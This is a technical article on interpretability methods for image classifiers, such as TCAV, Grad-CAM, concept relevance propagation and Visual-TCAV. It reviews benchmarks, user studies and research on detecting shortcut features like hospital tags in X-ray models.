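Suppose a dog covers 2,000 pixels, and their scores add up to 800 in the object network and 200 in the scene network. The average scores per pixel are 0.4 and 0.1, so the contrast is 0.3.

TCAV needs no outline because its contrast is the difference between the two networks' TCAV scores for "dog". To find the dog vector, the researchers compared 100 images of dogs in scenes with 100 scenes without objects. They tested several layers, dropped the scores that failed a significance test and averaged the rest.

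TCAV and Grad-CAM had high contrast scores. The plain gradient, SmoothGrad, integrated gradients, guided backpropagation and the gradient multiplied by the input changed much less between the networks. Guided backpropagation showed the dog's edges whether or not the network used the dog.

But a larger contrast doesn't necessarily mean a more accurate heatmap. The researchers scaled every heatmap to run from 0 to 1 and counted only positive scores. Two methods could both highlight only the dog in the object network and highlight nothing on it in the scene network. In the object network, one might give every dog pixel a score of 1, while the other gives 5% of them a score of 1 and the rest 0. Both locate the evidence correctly, but their contrasts are 1 and 0.05. This favors Grad-CAM, which highlights broad patches, over methods that highlight scattered pixels.

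A higher contrast isn't always better for TCAV either. A concept that the network ignores should have an average TCAV score of 0.5, so Schrouff and colleagues take 0.5 as the correct contrast when the other network's score is 1. A score of 0 in the scene network would raise the contrast to 1, but it would wrongly suggest that dogs consistently lower the scene's logit. In Yang and Kim's test, random vectors that represented no concept also gave TCAV a contrast of −0.3. With more example images, the contrast improved for Schrouff and colleagues' integrated conceptual sensitivity, but not consistently for the original TCAV score.

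### A dog in one to ten scene classes

Yang and Kim also trained ten scene networks that varied in how useful dogs were for identifying the scene. In the training images for the first network, dogs appeared only in bamboo forests, so a dog identified the scene. For the second, they appeared in two scene classes, and so on up to all ten, where a dog gave no information about the scene. The classes without dogs contained no pasted objects, according to the benchmark's PyPI download page, *BAM*.

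Removing the dog from pictures of bamboo forests showed how much each network depended on it. Accuracy fell from 97% to 78% in the network trained with dogs only in bamboo forests, but just from 95% to 93% in the network trained with dogs in every scene. The researchers then subtracted each method's dog score in this last network from its score in each of the others, and checked whether the differences correlated with the drop in accuracy. TCAV had the highest correlation, closely followed by Grad-CAM.

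This ranking is better evidence than the simple contrast because a correlation doesn't depend on a method's scale. But the drop in accuracy stayed at roughly 14 to 21 percentage points through the first half of the series and then nearly vanished. A method could therefore get a high correlation by separating the networks that needed dogs from those that didn't, without measuring finer differences in importance.

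### Where plain gradients did well

Yang and Kim did not apply the benchmark's other two measures to TCAV because it explains a class rather than a single image. Concept sensitivity gives a number for each image, but it doesn't score regions, so it would need a different version of these tests.

The input dependence rate uses only the scene network. It compares the heatmap score of the same region of a scene with and without a pasted object. The region should score lower with the object, because the object is irrelevant to this network and the part of the scene it hides might be useful. The rate is the share of images in which the score is lower, and random outlines give 50%. Grad-CAM and the plain gradient had the highest rates.

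The input independence rate tests whether a heatmap stays the same when a visible change has no effect on the output. The researchers pasted a picture of a dog into a scene and adjusted the dog's pixels until the logits hardly differed from those for the original scene, while the dog remained clearly visible. They counted the images in which the average heatmap score in the dog's region changed by less than 10%. Most methods wrongly treated the dog as important in more than 80% of the 100 images, but Grad-CAM and the plain gradient did not.

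Yang and Kim suggest that integrated gradients and the gradient multiplied by the input fail because both multiply by the pixel values, so a visible dog shows up in the map. Another possible explanation is that the adjusted dog affects the logit in both directions. For example, it might raise the logit by 3 through some pixels and lower it by 3 through others. A method that measures contributions would correctly report both effects, and its signed scores would sum to zero. Because Yang and Kim counted only positive scores, they would record the +3 as an error.

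These results don't count against heatmaps in general. Grad-CAM did well on all three measures, and the plain gradient did well on two of them despite its low contrast between networks. *Quantitative Evaluations on Saliency Methods* (Li, Bai and colleagues, 2020) extended the benchmark to more objects and scenes and added other kinds of test. No method was best on every measure, but Grad-CAM and RISE did fairly well on most. RISE hides random parts of a picture and gives more weight to the parts that are visible when the class score is high.

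### The cost of an outline

Averaging a heatmap over an object requires an outline of that object. Yang and Kim took their outlines from Microsoft COCO, a photo collection with a label for every object pixel. For ordinary photographs, a user would need to outline the concept in each image, by hand or with another network. A concept test requires example images, but the user can collect them once and apply the resulting vector to any number of images.

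An outline can't separate concepts that occupy the same pixels. De Santis and colleagues give the example of a golf ball's dimples and round shape. Averaging a heatmap over the ball gives one number for both, so it can't show which one the network used. The pasted objects avoid this problem because each is a single concept with a clear edge. Yeh and colleagues note that the contrast score can only evaluate the benchmark's own concepts and networks.

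### Splitting a heatmap by channel

Two later methods divide an explanation by concept without requiring outlines. In *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) start from the network's own channels, which are the grids of activations that Grad-CAM weights and adds up.

Their method, concept relevance propagation, extends the layer-wise relevance propagation described earlier. If unit $i$ sends $z_{ij}$ to unit $j$, and $z_j$ is the total that $j$ receives, then $i$ gets the share

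$$R_{i\leftarrow j} = \frac{z_{ij}}{z_j}\,R_j$$

of $j$'s relevance $R_j$. Concept relevance propagation adds a switch, $\delta_j$, which is 1 for units in a chosen channel and 0 for the others in that layer:

$$R_{i\leftarrow j} = \frac{z_{ij}}{z_j}\,\delta_j\,R_j.$$

Only relevance that passes through the chosen channel reaches the pixels, so the heatmap shows relevance for that channel alone. Its scores add up to the channel's contribution to the prediction.

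In an invented example, a "dog" logit of 10 comes from two channels, one that detects fur and one that detects eyes.

| Channel | Dog's body | Dog's head | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fur | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Eyes | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Ordinary heatmap | 4 | 6 | 10 |

The separate maps show that fur contributed more than the eyes, partly through the fur on the head. The ordinary heatmap puts most of the relevance on the head, so a reader could wrongly conclude that the eyes mattered most.

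The user still has to find out what each channel detects. A common approach is to look at the images that activate the channel most strongly. Achtibat and colleagues instead choose the images in which the channel has the most relevance for a prediction, because a strong activation may have little effect on the output. They mask everything except the relevant parts of each image, and the user names the concept from what remains, so nobody has to collect concept examples in advance.

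They applied the method to a photograph of a northern flicker, a spotted woodpecker. The ordinary map highlighted the head, as it did for almost every bird they examined. The channel maps showed that the dotted texture on the body was the most relevant concept. A channel for red spots also responded to a red stripe in the tail, which was not apparent from the ordinary map.

The method can also reveal a shortcut that nobody suspected. In a photograph of a safe, an ordinary heatmap highlighted a band across the middle that contained a watermark. The most relevant channels detected the white strokes of written characters. When the researchers searched for other classes that used one of these channels, they found similar watermarks, many of them hard to see, on images of whistles, mops, screws and can openers. The same channel also helped the network recognise a puma's whiskers and a spider's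 web, so deleting it could damage legitimate predictions.

Finding a shortcut doesn't show that a prediction depends on it. The researchers set the 20 channels most relevant to the watermark to zero, one after another, and concluded that these channels helped the network but weren't decisive for recognising the safe, since other features of the photograph were enough.

### People looking for a black border

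Achtibat and colleagues also tested whether people could use these explanations. They trained two networks, only one of which relied on a thick black border around the image. They showed people explanations for images with the border and asked whether the border had affected the prediction. They tested five explanation methods, each with a separate group of 25 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk.

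| Explanation | Correct when the border mattered | Correct when it didn't |
|---|---|---|
| Concept relevance propagation | 89.1% | 72.6% |
| Grad-CAM | 74.9% | 52.6% |
| Integrated gradients | 53.7% | 49.7% |

People did no better than chance with integrated gradients, much as in the caption experiment, but they reported the highest confidence. Grad-CAM came second overall, but people who saw its maps were close to chance when the border was irrelevant. People did best with concept relevance propagation in both conditions, although they rated its explanations the least clear.

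People wrongly blamed the border in 27.4% of the cases where it had no effect, and even that rate would matter in practice. If one network in ten relied on borders and people answered at the rates in the table, about 73% of their "yes" answers would be wrong, because networks that ignored borders would outnumber those that relied on them nine to one. As in the caption experiment, the participants already knew which artifact to look for.

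The method inherits the weaknesses of relevance propagation. *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023) finds that relevance propagation can locate evidence better than every other method tested, but only with carefully chosen rules for dividing the relevance. Its performance also depends on the network's architecture.

Another limitation is the simplifying assumption that each channel represents one concept. The researchers acknowledge that a concept often spans several channels. A single channel can also detect more than one concept, as does the one that detects both watermarks and whiskers. A user who wants to know about stripes may not find a channel that represents them.

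### Locating a concept the user chose

Visual-TCAV, the method that De Santis and colleagues tested with letter tags, starts from the user's example images, so it can combine several channels into one concept. It subtracts the average activations of random images from those of the concept examples, then averages the result over all positions to get one weight $p_i$ for each channel $i$. A large weight means the channel is much more active when the concept is present.

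The next step is to map the concept. If $F_i$ is the grid of activations for channel $i$ in the picture under study, the concept map is

$$M = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_i p_i F_i\Big).$$

The method rescales this map to run from 0 to 1, using typical values from the concept examples and the random images as the limits. A picture without the concept should therefore have a dark map. Scaling each map by its own highest and lowest values instead makes part of almost every map bright. On images without the letter "C", the map for "C" had an average brightness of 0.003 with the shared limits and 0.44 with separate scaling.

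This map shows where the layer detects the concept, whether or not the prediction depends on it. To measure the effect on a class, the method applies integrated gradients to the layer's activations, starting from a baseline of zero. It discards negative contributions and rescales the rest. For the class whose logit rises most above the baseline, they add up to 1, and for other classes they add up to proportionally less. The concept's score is

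$$A = \sum_{\text{positions}} \hat{M} \sum_i \hat{p}_i\,I_i,$$

where $\hat{M}$ is the rescaled map and $I_i$ contains the contributions from channel $i$. The weights $\hat{p}_i$ are the positive channel weights divided by the largest one, with negative weights set to zero.

For example, suppose a layer has two channels and two positions, one on a zebra and one on the grass beside it. The channels' weights for "striped" are 1 and 0.5, and the concept map is 1 on the zebra and 0 on the grass. The two channels contribute 0.4 and 0.2 on the zebra, and 0.1 and 0.3 on the grass. The grass adds nothing to the score because the map is 0 there, so the score is 1 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5.

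Visual-TCAV uses the concept vector to determine which existing contributions belong to the concept, whereas the concept test moves the activations along that vector. A channel that helps detect both "car" and "wheel" can count towards both scores, so the scores for different concepts shouldn't be added together. Averaging one concept's scores over many images gives a result for the whole class.

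Besides the experiment with tags, De Santis and colleagues tested 49 pairs of concepts and classes on larger networks. They gradually removed the part of the activations that lay along the concept's direction and measured the class logit. In ResNet50V2, the logit averaged 14.2 as they removed the highest-ranked concept, 18.4 for the second and 18.9 for the third. The method's ranking matched the order of these effects in three of the four networks and nearly matched it in the fourth, InceptionV3.

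The results were also fairly stable. Replacing the zero baseline with average activations or random noise barely changed how images ranked by concept score. For "striped", using 30 example images instead of 120 changed the average score by less than 0.01.

Like the concept test, Visual-TCAV still depends on the user's choice of concepts and examples. It also discards negative contributions, so it can't show that a concept counts against a class in a network with many classes.

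Another weakness of the removal test is that it uses the same concept vector as the score. If the vector for "striped" actually represented grass, both the score and the test could correctly measure the importance of grass but attribute it to stripes. The concept map would help because it would highlight the grass instead of the zebra. It would not help if the vector represented black-and-white contrast, which appears in the same place as the stripes.

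## X-ray classifiers trained to use a shortcut

The people who judged heatmaps in the caption and border experiments knew which cue to look for, but an engineer who receives a finished network usually doesn't. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied this harder case in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They imagined an engineer checking a network that detects arthritis in knee X-rays. The engineer doesn't know that the network relies on a hospital's tag in the pictures. The tag is a shortcut, a signal that predicts the label in the training data but has no meaningful link to the task.

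### Building networks with a known fault

The researchers trained networks for three tasks: sorting hand X-rays into five age groups, grading arthritis in knee X-rays on a five-step scale, and identifying ten breeds of dog. To create a shortcut, they added a tag reading "MGH", a pair of vertical stripes or a blurred background to the training images of one class. In the hand X-rays, this signal marked the "pre-puberty" group, so a network could recognise that group without relying on the bones.

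They then measured whether each network had learned the shortcut. They took pictures without the signal that the network had assigned to other classes, added the signal, and counted how many switched to the marked class:

$$\text{spurious score} = \frac{\text{pictures that switch to the marked class}}{\text{pictures first assigned to other classes}}$$

If adding the tag moves 900 of 1,000 hand X-rays into "pre-puberty", the score is 0.9. Adebayo and colleagues counted a network as faulty if its score was above 0.85 for one of the signals, and as sound only if it was below 0.1 for every class and all three signals.

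Adding the signal is a stronger check than removing the captions in the cab experiment, because the signal contradicts the rest of the picture. The results apply to strong shortcuts, since the gap between the cut-offs is wide. A network with a score of 0.4 would be worrying in a hospital, but it belongs to neither group.

The score counts only changes in the predicted class, so even a sound network may respond to the tag a little. Suppose the tag raises the "pre-puberty" logit by 1 in every picture, but another class always leads by 3. The predicted class never changes, so the score is 0.

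### Heatmaps when the shortcut is known

Adebayo and colleagues asked whether each method reveals a known shortcut in a faulty network, would raise concern about an unknown one, and gives a false alarm on a sound network.

To check whether heatmaps reveal a known shortcut, the researchers gave images containing the shortcut signal to networks that relied on it. They compared each heatmap with the correct map, which marks only the signal. To check for false alarms, they made the same comparison with networks that did not rely on the signal, where a close match would wrongly suggest a shortcut. They tested the plain gradient, SmoothGrad, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation.

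Similarity here means the structural similarity index (SSIM), a standard measure from image processing. The researchers treat 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high. These are the results for the tag:

| Heatmap method | Hands, faulty network | Hands, sound network | Dogs, faulty network | Dogs, sound network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
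| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

On hand X-rays, the faulty networks' heatmaps matched the right answer fairly well, scoring 0.65 to 0.81. Someone who already suspected the tag could probably confirm it by looking at the heatmap of a tagged image. But the sound networks' heatmaps also scored 0.46 to 0.61. On dog photographs they scored 0.73 to 0.81, almost as high as the faulty networks' heatmaps, and with the plain gradient they scored higher. A bright tag in the heatmap of a dog photograph is therefore poor evidence that the network relies on the tag.

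Some of this similarity may come from the measure itself. SSIM compares two pictures patch by patch and averages the results. For patches $x$ and $y$ it is

$$\frac{(2\mu_x\mu_y + c_1)(2\sigma_{xy} + c_2)}{(\mu_x^2 + \mu_y^2 + c_1)(\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2 + c_2)},$$

where $\mu$ is a patch's average brightness, $\sigma^2$ its variance, $\sigma_{xy}$ the covariance between the two, and $c_1$ and $c_2$ are small constants. If both patches are black, everything except the constants is zero and the result is 1. The right answer is black everywhere except on the tag, so any map with large dark areas will partly match it. Suppose a map has 100 patches, of which the tag covers four. A heatmap that is black in 50 of the other patches and completely unlike the right answer elsewhere scores 0.5 without marking the tag at all.

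The gap in scores between faulty and sound networks is more informative than either score alone, because the right answer has the same dark areas for both. The gap was 0.09 to 0.21 on hand X-rays, depending on the method, and at most 0.07 on dog images.

All four methods did badly on the blurred background, even when the researchers knew about it. Similarity to the right answer ranged from 0.13 to 0.35 across the three tasks. Blur is a relation between neighbouring pixels, spread over a large area, and a heatmap has no obvious way to show it.

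### Heatmaps when nobody suspects the tag

To simulate an unknown shortcut, Adebayo and colleagues took images without the shortcut signal and compared the heatmaps of networks trained to use the shortcut with those of normal networks. If the two look alike, the shortcut network's heatmap would not alert an engineer to the problem. For hand X-ray networks trained to use the tag, the similarity was 0.75 for guided backpropagation and 0.35 to 0.39 for the other three methods.

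The researchers conclude that the heatmaps don't reveal an unknown tag. That is plausible, because a ReLU that responds to tags may be off in an ordinary picture and so not affect the heatmap. But the figures are weak evidence for it. On the researchers' scale, a similarity of 0.35 means that the maps differ considerably. Two networks without the shortcut would also produce different maps if they were trained from different random starting weights. Without their similarity as a baseline, we can't tell whether 0.35 reflects the shortcut or ordinary variation between networks.

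Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, criticise the measures on similar grounds. In a constructed test, they compared heatmaps of pure noise with heatmaps that perfectly marked a planted stripe. The measure for known shortcuts gave the perfect heatmaps 1.000 and the noise 0.965.

They propose training a classifier to tell faulty networks from sound ones by their explanations. For each shortcut, they trained 100 networks of each kind on simple computer-drawn shapes and held back 30 of each kind for testing. With heatmaps from integrated gradients, the classifier's accuracy was between 72% and 83% on one collection of shapes and at least 98.7% on the other. It was almost as accurate on the second collection when the pictures contained no shortcut and came from unaffected classes, although people could see no sign of a fault in those heatmaps.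 With a concept-extraction method other than TCAV, accuracy was lower, at 57% to 74%.

The heatmaps therefore contained information about the fault that people couldn't see. Nobody had to name the shortcut to use this information, but it took 70 faulty networks that shared the shortcut. An engineer who has only one network and doesn't know what is wrong with it has no examples to train such a classifier on.

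### The concept test on the same networks

For the hand X-rays, Adebayo and colleagues tested TCAV with the concepts a radiologist would examine: three sets of finger joints, the two bones of the forearm, and the wrist. A radiologist labelled 325 images for each concept. The researchers also tested the planted signals as concepts, and fitted each concept vector 100 times. For the dogs, the concepts included ear shape, head type and colour.

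The researchers compared sets of TCAV scores with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. TCAV detected the shortcut when they tested for the tag or the stripes, but not when they tested for blur, even though they had supplied examples of exactly the right concept. TCAV gave fewer false alarms than the heatmaps did, since its scores correctly showed when networks didn't rely on the signals. In other settings, however, correlated concepts can cause false alarms.

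When the researchers tested only the ordinary concepts, they found no significant difference between faulty and sound networks. A simple model shows why. Suppose $b$ measures a sign of age in the bones and $t$ indicates whether the tag is present. A sound network computes the logit $2b$, and a faulty one computes $2b + 5t$. The sensitivity to $b$ is 2 in both. Only a test along $t$ distinguishes them, because the sensitivity to $t$ is 0 in the sound network and 5 in the faulty one.

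Real networks could behave differently, because training puts less pressure on a network to learn about bones when it can rely on the tag. The test might also have missed a moderate change. If it compares six scores from each network, one per concept, the largest gap must be at least five sixths to be significant at the 0.05 level. The result is therefore better evidence that scores for ordinary concepts didn't clearly reveal the shortcut than that the two kinds of network treated bones identically.

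### What each measure can miss

A concept test measures sensitivity only to the concepts someone chooses to test, so it won't detect sensitivity to hospital tags unless somebody collects pictures of them. A heatmap can highlight a tag that nobody suspected, as one did with the watermark on the photograph of a safe.

To see the shortcut in a heatmap, the engineer has to open a picture that contains it and ask for the heatmap of the class it marks. Suppose one X-ray in 50 has a tag. Someone who looks at 20 heatmaps has a 33% chance of seeing a tagged picture, and needs to look at 149 to raise that chance to 95%. Delzer and Bender (2026) also say in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* that someone without prior knowledge of the shortcut has to examine many heatmaps before ruling out a shortcut. Because heatmaps can give false alarms, a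 bright tag would need a further check, such as adding the tag to other pictures and checking whether the prediction changes.

In this experiment, TCAV missed the blur, as the heatmaps did. A concept test should have the advantage over a heatmap for a diffuse property such as blur or overall brightness, because a concept vector can represent a property without a location.

Adebayo and colleagues also tested Automatic Concept Extraction, which cuts pictures into segments and groups similar segments into candidate concepts, so nobody has to name the concepts. The segmentation step isolated the tag in only 25% of examples and was ineffective for the stripes and the blur.

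### Two hundred people judge a dog classifier

The user study by Adebayo and colleagues used the dog classifiers and, unlike the caption experiment, showed people TCAV scores. Of the 200 participants, 51 were machine learning researchers or practitioners, 50 knew the field well, and 99 had limited or no familiarity with it.

The participants rated how likely they were to recommend a classifier for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The researchers randomly assigned them to two groups and told only one group about possible shortcuts. Participants saw SmoothGrad heatmaps, TCAV scores, influential training pictures or the predictions alone. Influential training pictures are those whose removal from training would most change the network's error on the picture in question. The median ratings were:

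| Explanation | Sound network, not told | Sound network, told | Faulty network, not told | Faulty network, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Only people who knew about possible shortcuts and saw TCAV scores rejected the faulty network, giving it a median rating of 2. They rated the sound network only one point higher, at 3.

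That gap is no wider than in several other conditions. People who saw TCAV scores without the warning rated the sound network 4 and the faulty one 3, as did people who saw SmoothGrad heatmaps with or without the warning. In the TCAV condition, both networks' ratings were one point lower with the warning, which put the faulty network below the midpoint of the scale. But as far as medians on a five-point scale can show, the warning didn't help people tell the two networks apart.

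Explanations made even the participants who had no warning more cautious about the faulty network. They rated it 4 with predictions alone and 3 with any of the three explanations, a statistically significant difference. But a 3 indicates hesitation rather than rejection, and the influential training pictures lowered the rating of the sound network just as much.

A common check on influential training pictures is to measure the share that belong to the same class as the picture under study. Adebayo and colleagues found that this share rose in the faulty networks, so the check could increase an engineer's confidence in a network that relies on a shortcut. Looking at influential pictures helps to expose a tag only if the engineer starts from a tagged picture and notices that the influential pictures have tags too.

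### Searching for shortcuts automatically

Since 2025, researchers have tested several methods that search for unknown shortcuts. A person who reads single heatmaps or tests a fixed list of concepts can still easily miss such a shortcut, but after these results it is no longer fair to conclude that explanations are useless for finding one.

One approach groups a collection's heatmaps by similarity, so that images the network classifies for the same odd reason end up together and a person can review a few groups instead of hundreds of maps. Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues (2025), in *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, applied this and related methods to several kinds of medical data, including chest X-rays. One shortcut in the X-rays was pacemakers, which appeared more often in patients with an enlarged heart. The researchers created a second shortcut by brightening some of the X-rays in that class.

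Together, the methods found every shortcut the researchers considered, but no single method found them all. When the researchers grouped photographs of skin by pixel heatmaps, the pictures with rulers were scattered, but they formed a group when the researchers used relevance scores from an inner layer. The added brightness was hard to see when they grouped the network's channels, but easy to find when they grouped pictures by their relevance scores. Comparing many explanations can therefore reveal a diffuse property such as brightness.

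Pahde and colleagues warn that a very common shortcut may not stand out as unusual, and that an unusual group may reflect a rare but valid medical sign. An expert still has to decide whether an unusual group reflects a shortcut or a valid sign. Delzer and Bender's comparison found that grouping heatmaps worked poorly for complex features, and for collections in which very few pictures break the link between shortcut and label. Medical collections often have both problems.

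Another approach reverses the order of a concept test by finding directions in the activations first and naming them afterwards. Vitry, Edgeworth and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail*, tested this approach on the Waterbirds dataset, in which 95% of the training pictures show waterbirds on water and landbirds on land. Their method splits the activations of picture patches into ten candidate concepts per class. It then moves the activations of misclassified pictures one step in the direction that corrects the error.

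If the network relies on the background, this step should add "water" to a waterbird that the network missed, and remove it from a landbird that the network took for a waterbird. The score for each candidate concept is

$$S = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(E_{\text{missed}} + E_{\text{wrongly included}}\right),$$

where $E_{\text{missed}}$ is the net share of missed pictures in which the step switches the concept on, and $E_{\text{wrongly included}}$ is the net share of wrongly included pictures in which it switches the concept off. With shares of 70% and 60%, the score is 0.65, above the threshold of 0.55 that the researchers chose.

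On Waterbirds, the concepts above the threshold were mostly background. Removing them from the activations raised accuracy on the group of pictures with the most errors from 45.9% to 63.8%, while removing the same number of random concepts resulted in 43.7%. This shows that the network used these concepts, which a high score alone would not show.

The method was less successful with a network that used gender as a shortcut for recognising blond hair. Signs of gender are spread over the whole picture, so the method found hair shape and length, which only partly match gender. Removing these concepts still raised accuracy for the worst group from 43.4% to 53.8%. The method also needs enough errors to analyse. If every "pre-puberty" X-ray in the test collection has a tag and no other X-ray does, the faulty network will make few mistakes.

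*"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026) proposes a way to search for shortcuts without relying on errors. The search finds the concept with the most influence on a class, then looks for other concepts that feed into that concept inside the network but rarely appear with it in pictures of the class. The paper gives examples for "freight car" and "hummingbird" in a network trained on ImageNet. Nobody planted a shortcut in that network, so the right answer is uncertain.

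An engineer may suspect a shortcut without knowing what the cue looks like. Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025), in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations*, studied networks that detect fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays and may use the patient's sex as a shortcut. They trained a second network to predict sex and a third, on balanced data, to detect the fluid. For each network, they ranked image regions by average heatmap score over the whole collection. If the tested network's ranking resembles the sex predictor's more than the balanced network's ranking does, the tested network may be using the same cues as the sex predictor. The comparison can distinguish a local cue from a diffuse one, even if doctors can't see either. It requires someone to suspect sex as the shortcut and have labels for it.

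*Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues, 2025) describes a language-model agent that proposes what a network might rely on, generates or edits pictures to test the idea, and revises it if the network's scores don't match. The method doesn't use heatmaps or concept vectors, and nobody has to supply a list of concepts. In tests on 130 classifiers built to rely on particular attributes, such as a colour or setting, the agent described that reliance better than versions that didn't check their own conclusions. It also found, in two widely used networks, that one recognised teachers partly by their classrooms and the other detected pedestrians partly by the crosswalk, neither of which had been reported before.

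Li and colleagues built two preferences into each of ten further classifiers. The agent found both in 80% of the classifiers that required the two together, but in only 20% of those for which either was enough, probably because it stopped after finding one. A network that predicts disease from either a hospital tag or a bright image would belong to the second group. The agent also depends on the quality of the pictures it generates, which the researchers expect to be a problem for rare subjects. They did not test it on X-rays.

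## Artificial birds and skin lesions: when the concept vector is wrong

A concept test for a hospital tag is informative only if the concept vector points towards the tag. The vector usually comes from a linear classifier, which can recognise a concept well even when its weights point in a different direction. The vector can also mix the concept with features that often appear with it, so the test may give a high score to a concept the network ignores.

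### The best separator can point the wrong way

*Navigating Neural Space* (Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) uses a model with two activations and a logit of $a_1 - a_2$ to illustrate the problem. Adding the concept raises both activations equally, so the logit stays the same. The gradient is (1, −1) and the concept direction is (1, 1), so their dot product is 1 − 1 = 0.

Here are four invented pictures for this model, in which the lighting also changes the second activation.

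| Picture | First activation | Second activation |
|---|---|---|
| No concept, dark | 0 | −5 |
| No concept, bright | 0 | 5 |
| Concept, dark | 1 | −4 |
| Concept, bright | 1 | 6 |

A support vector machine finds the widest gap between the two groups. The first activation separates them perfectly and lighting dominates the second, so the fitted direction is (1, 0). The sensitivity along it is 1 for every picture, so the TCAV score is 1. This score implies that the concept always raises the logit, but the concept has no effect on it.

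The classifier still detects the concept well by giving little weight to noisy activations. It may even give weight to an activation that doesn't contain the concept. If the first activation is the concept plus some noise and the second is the same noise alone, subtracting the second from the first recovers the concept exactly. The fitted direction is then (1, −1), although adding the concept changes only the first activation.

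Pahde and colleagues avoid this by reversing the regression. Instead of predicting the concept label $t$ from the activations $a$, they predict each activation from the label. The least-squares slopes form the pattern-based vector:

$$v = \frac{\mathrm{cov}(a, t)}{\mathrm{var}(t)}$$

For yes/no labels, let $t$ be 1 for pictures with the concept and 0 for pictures without it, and let $p$ be the share of pictures with it. The covariance is then $p(1-p)(\bar a_1 - \bar a_0)$, where $\bar a_1$ and $\bar a_0$ are the average activations of the two groups, and the variance is $p(1-p)$. Dividing the covariance by the variance gives the vector $\bar a_1 - \bar a_0$, the difference of the group averages. FastCAV uses the same difference, but for speed rather than accuracy. In the four pictures the averages are (1, 1) and (0, 0), so the vector is (1, 1) and the sensitivity is correctly 0.

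Over many slightly different fits, the TCAV score would average about 0.5, which Pahde and colleagues give as the expected score.

The two vectors also react differently to scale. Multiplying one activation by 1,000 makes both the concept's effect on it and its entry in the pattern-based vector 1,000 times larger. An unpenalised logistic regression, a common linear classifier, instead gives that activation a weight 1,000 times smaller. Putting all activations on the same scale first reduces the problem, but users often skip this step.

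### Birds, timestamps and brightness

Pahde and colleagues compared the vectors in trained networks using computer-drawn birds of ten classes. A single part, such as a red wing of a certain shape, defined each class, and the other parts were random. A network can recognise a class only by its defining part, so the TCAV score for that part should be far from the neutral 0.5.

In two of three networks, VGG16 and EfficientNet-B0, the pattern-based vectors gave scores as far from 0.5 as possible for every class, while the vectors from four kinds of linear classifier gave scores closer to 0.5 on average. In ResNet18 all the vectors did equally well. The measure ignores direction, so it would also treat a score of 0 as perfect, even though that would mean a bird's own wing counts against its class. Maps of the sensitivity at each position suggest that the pattern-based vectors had the right sign,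 because the maps for these vectors show positive sensitivity on the defining part. In one VGG16 example, by contrast, noise elsewhere in the picture made the total sensitivity negative for the support vector machine's vector.

The researchers also planted two shortcuts. They added a timestamp to 1% of the melanoma pictures in a skin lesion collection, and they brightened 20% of the hand X-rays from one age group, a change that no single region of a heatmap can show.

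For the birds and both shortcuts, they had pairs of pictures with and without the concept, which showed the true direction in which adding it moved the activations. At all 13 convolutional layers of VGG16, the pattern-based vector was closer to this direction than the support vector machine's vector, though the support vector machine was better at separating pictures with the concept from those without it. The comparison favours the pattern-based vector almost by definition, since both it and the true direction are differences between activations with and without the concept. But a sensitivity test has to use this direction for its result to describe the effect of adding the concept.

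In a more practical test, the researchers checked whether the vectors could help remove the shortcuts. They trained the networks further with a penalty on the squared concept sensitivity, which discourages reliance on whatever the vector represents. They then added the shortcut to every test picture and measured accuracy.

| Network and shortcut | Before | After, support vector machine | After, pattern-based vector |
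|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, brightness | 48% | 73% | 67% |
| ResNet18, timestamp | 54% | 59% | 73% |
| EfficientNet-B0, brightness | 46% | 50% | 61% |
| EfficientNet-B0, timestamp | 55% | 54% | 61% |

The pattern-based vector did better in three of the four cases. In the other case, the researchers suspect that other useful signals were correlated with brightness. The gain for ResNet18 with timestamps came with a drop in accuracy on pictures without timestamps, from 84% to 76%, compared with 82% for the support vector machine.

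The ordinary vector is still better for deciding whether a picture contains the concept. For example, a concept bottleneck model built from concept vectors after the network is trained needs good detection, and its final classifier can compensate for a tilted direction.

### Whatever comes with the concept

Subtracting averages cancels variation unrelated to the concept, but not the features that usually accompany it, such as the pasture around a horse. Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, tested how well a classifier can do with such features alone. They trained classifiers to detect 148 kinds of object from the activations of a ResNet-50. They then took pictures without horses that the "horse" classifier had wrongly accepted and used them as the "horse" examples for a second classifier.

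The second classifiers had no examples of the object, yet they detected it with an average accuracy of 74%, against 81% for the first ones and 50% for guessing. The average cosine between the two vectors was 0.62, higher than the 0.44 between "sink" and "toilet". Some of that similarity arises because the researchers chose pictures that already lay on the "horse" side of the first classifier's boundary. Some of the misclassified pictures may also show parts that the object has, as a cow has legs like a horse. The accuracy figures still show that a vector can pass the usual check without representing the intended object.

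The researchers also replaced the backgrounds of the test pictures with random ones. Accuracy fell from 83% to 55% for ordinary vectors and from 80% to 54% for pattern-based ones. The altered pictures look unnatural, which may explain part of the drop. Vectors fitted to the objects' outlines started lower, at 63%, but fell only to 59%.

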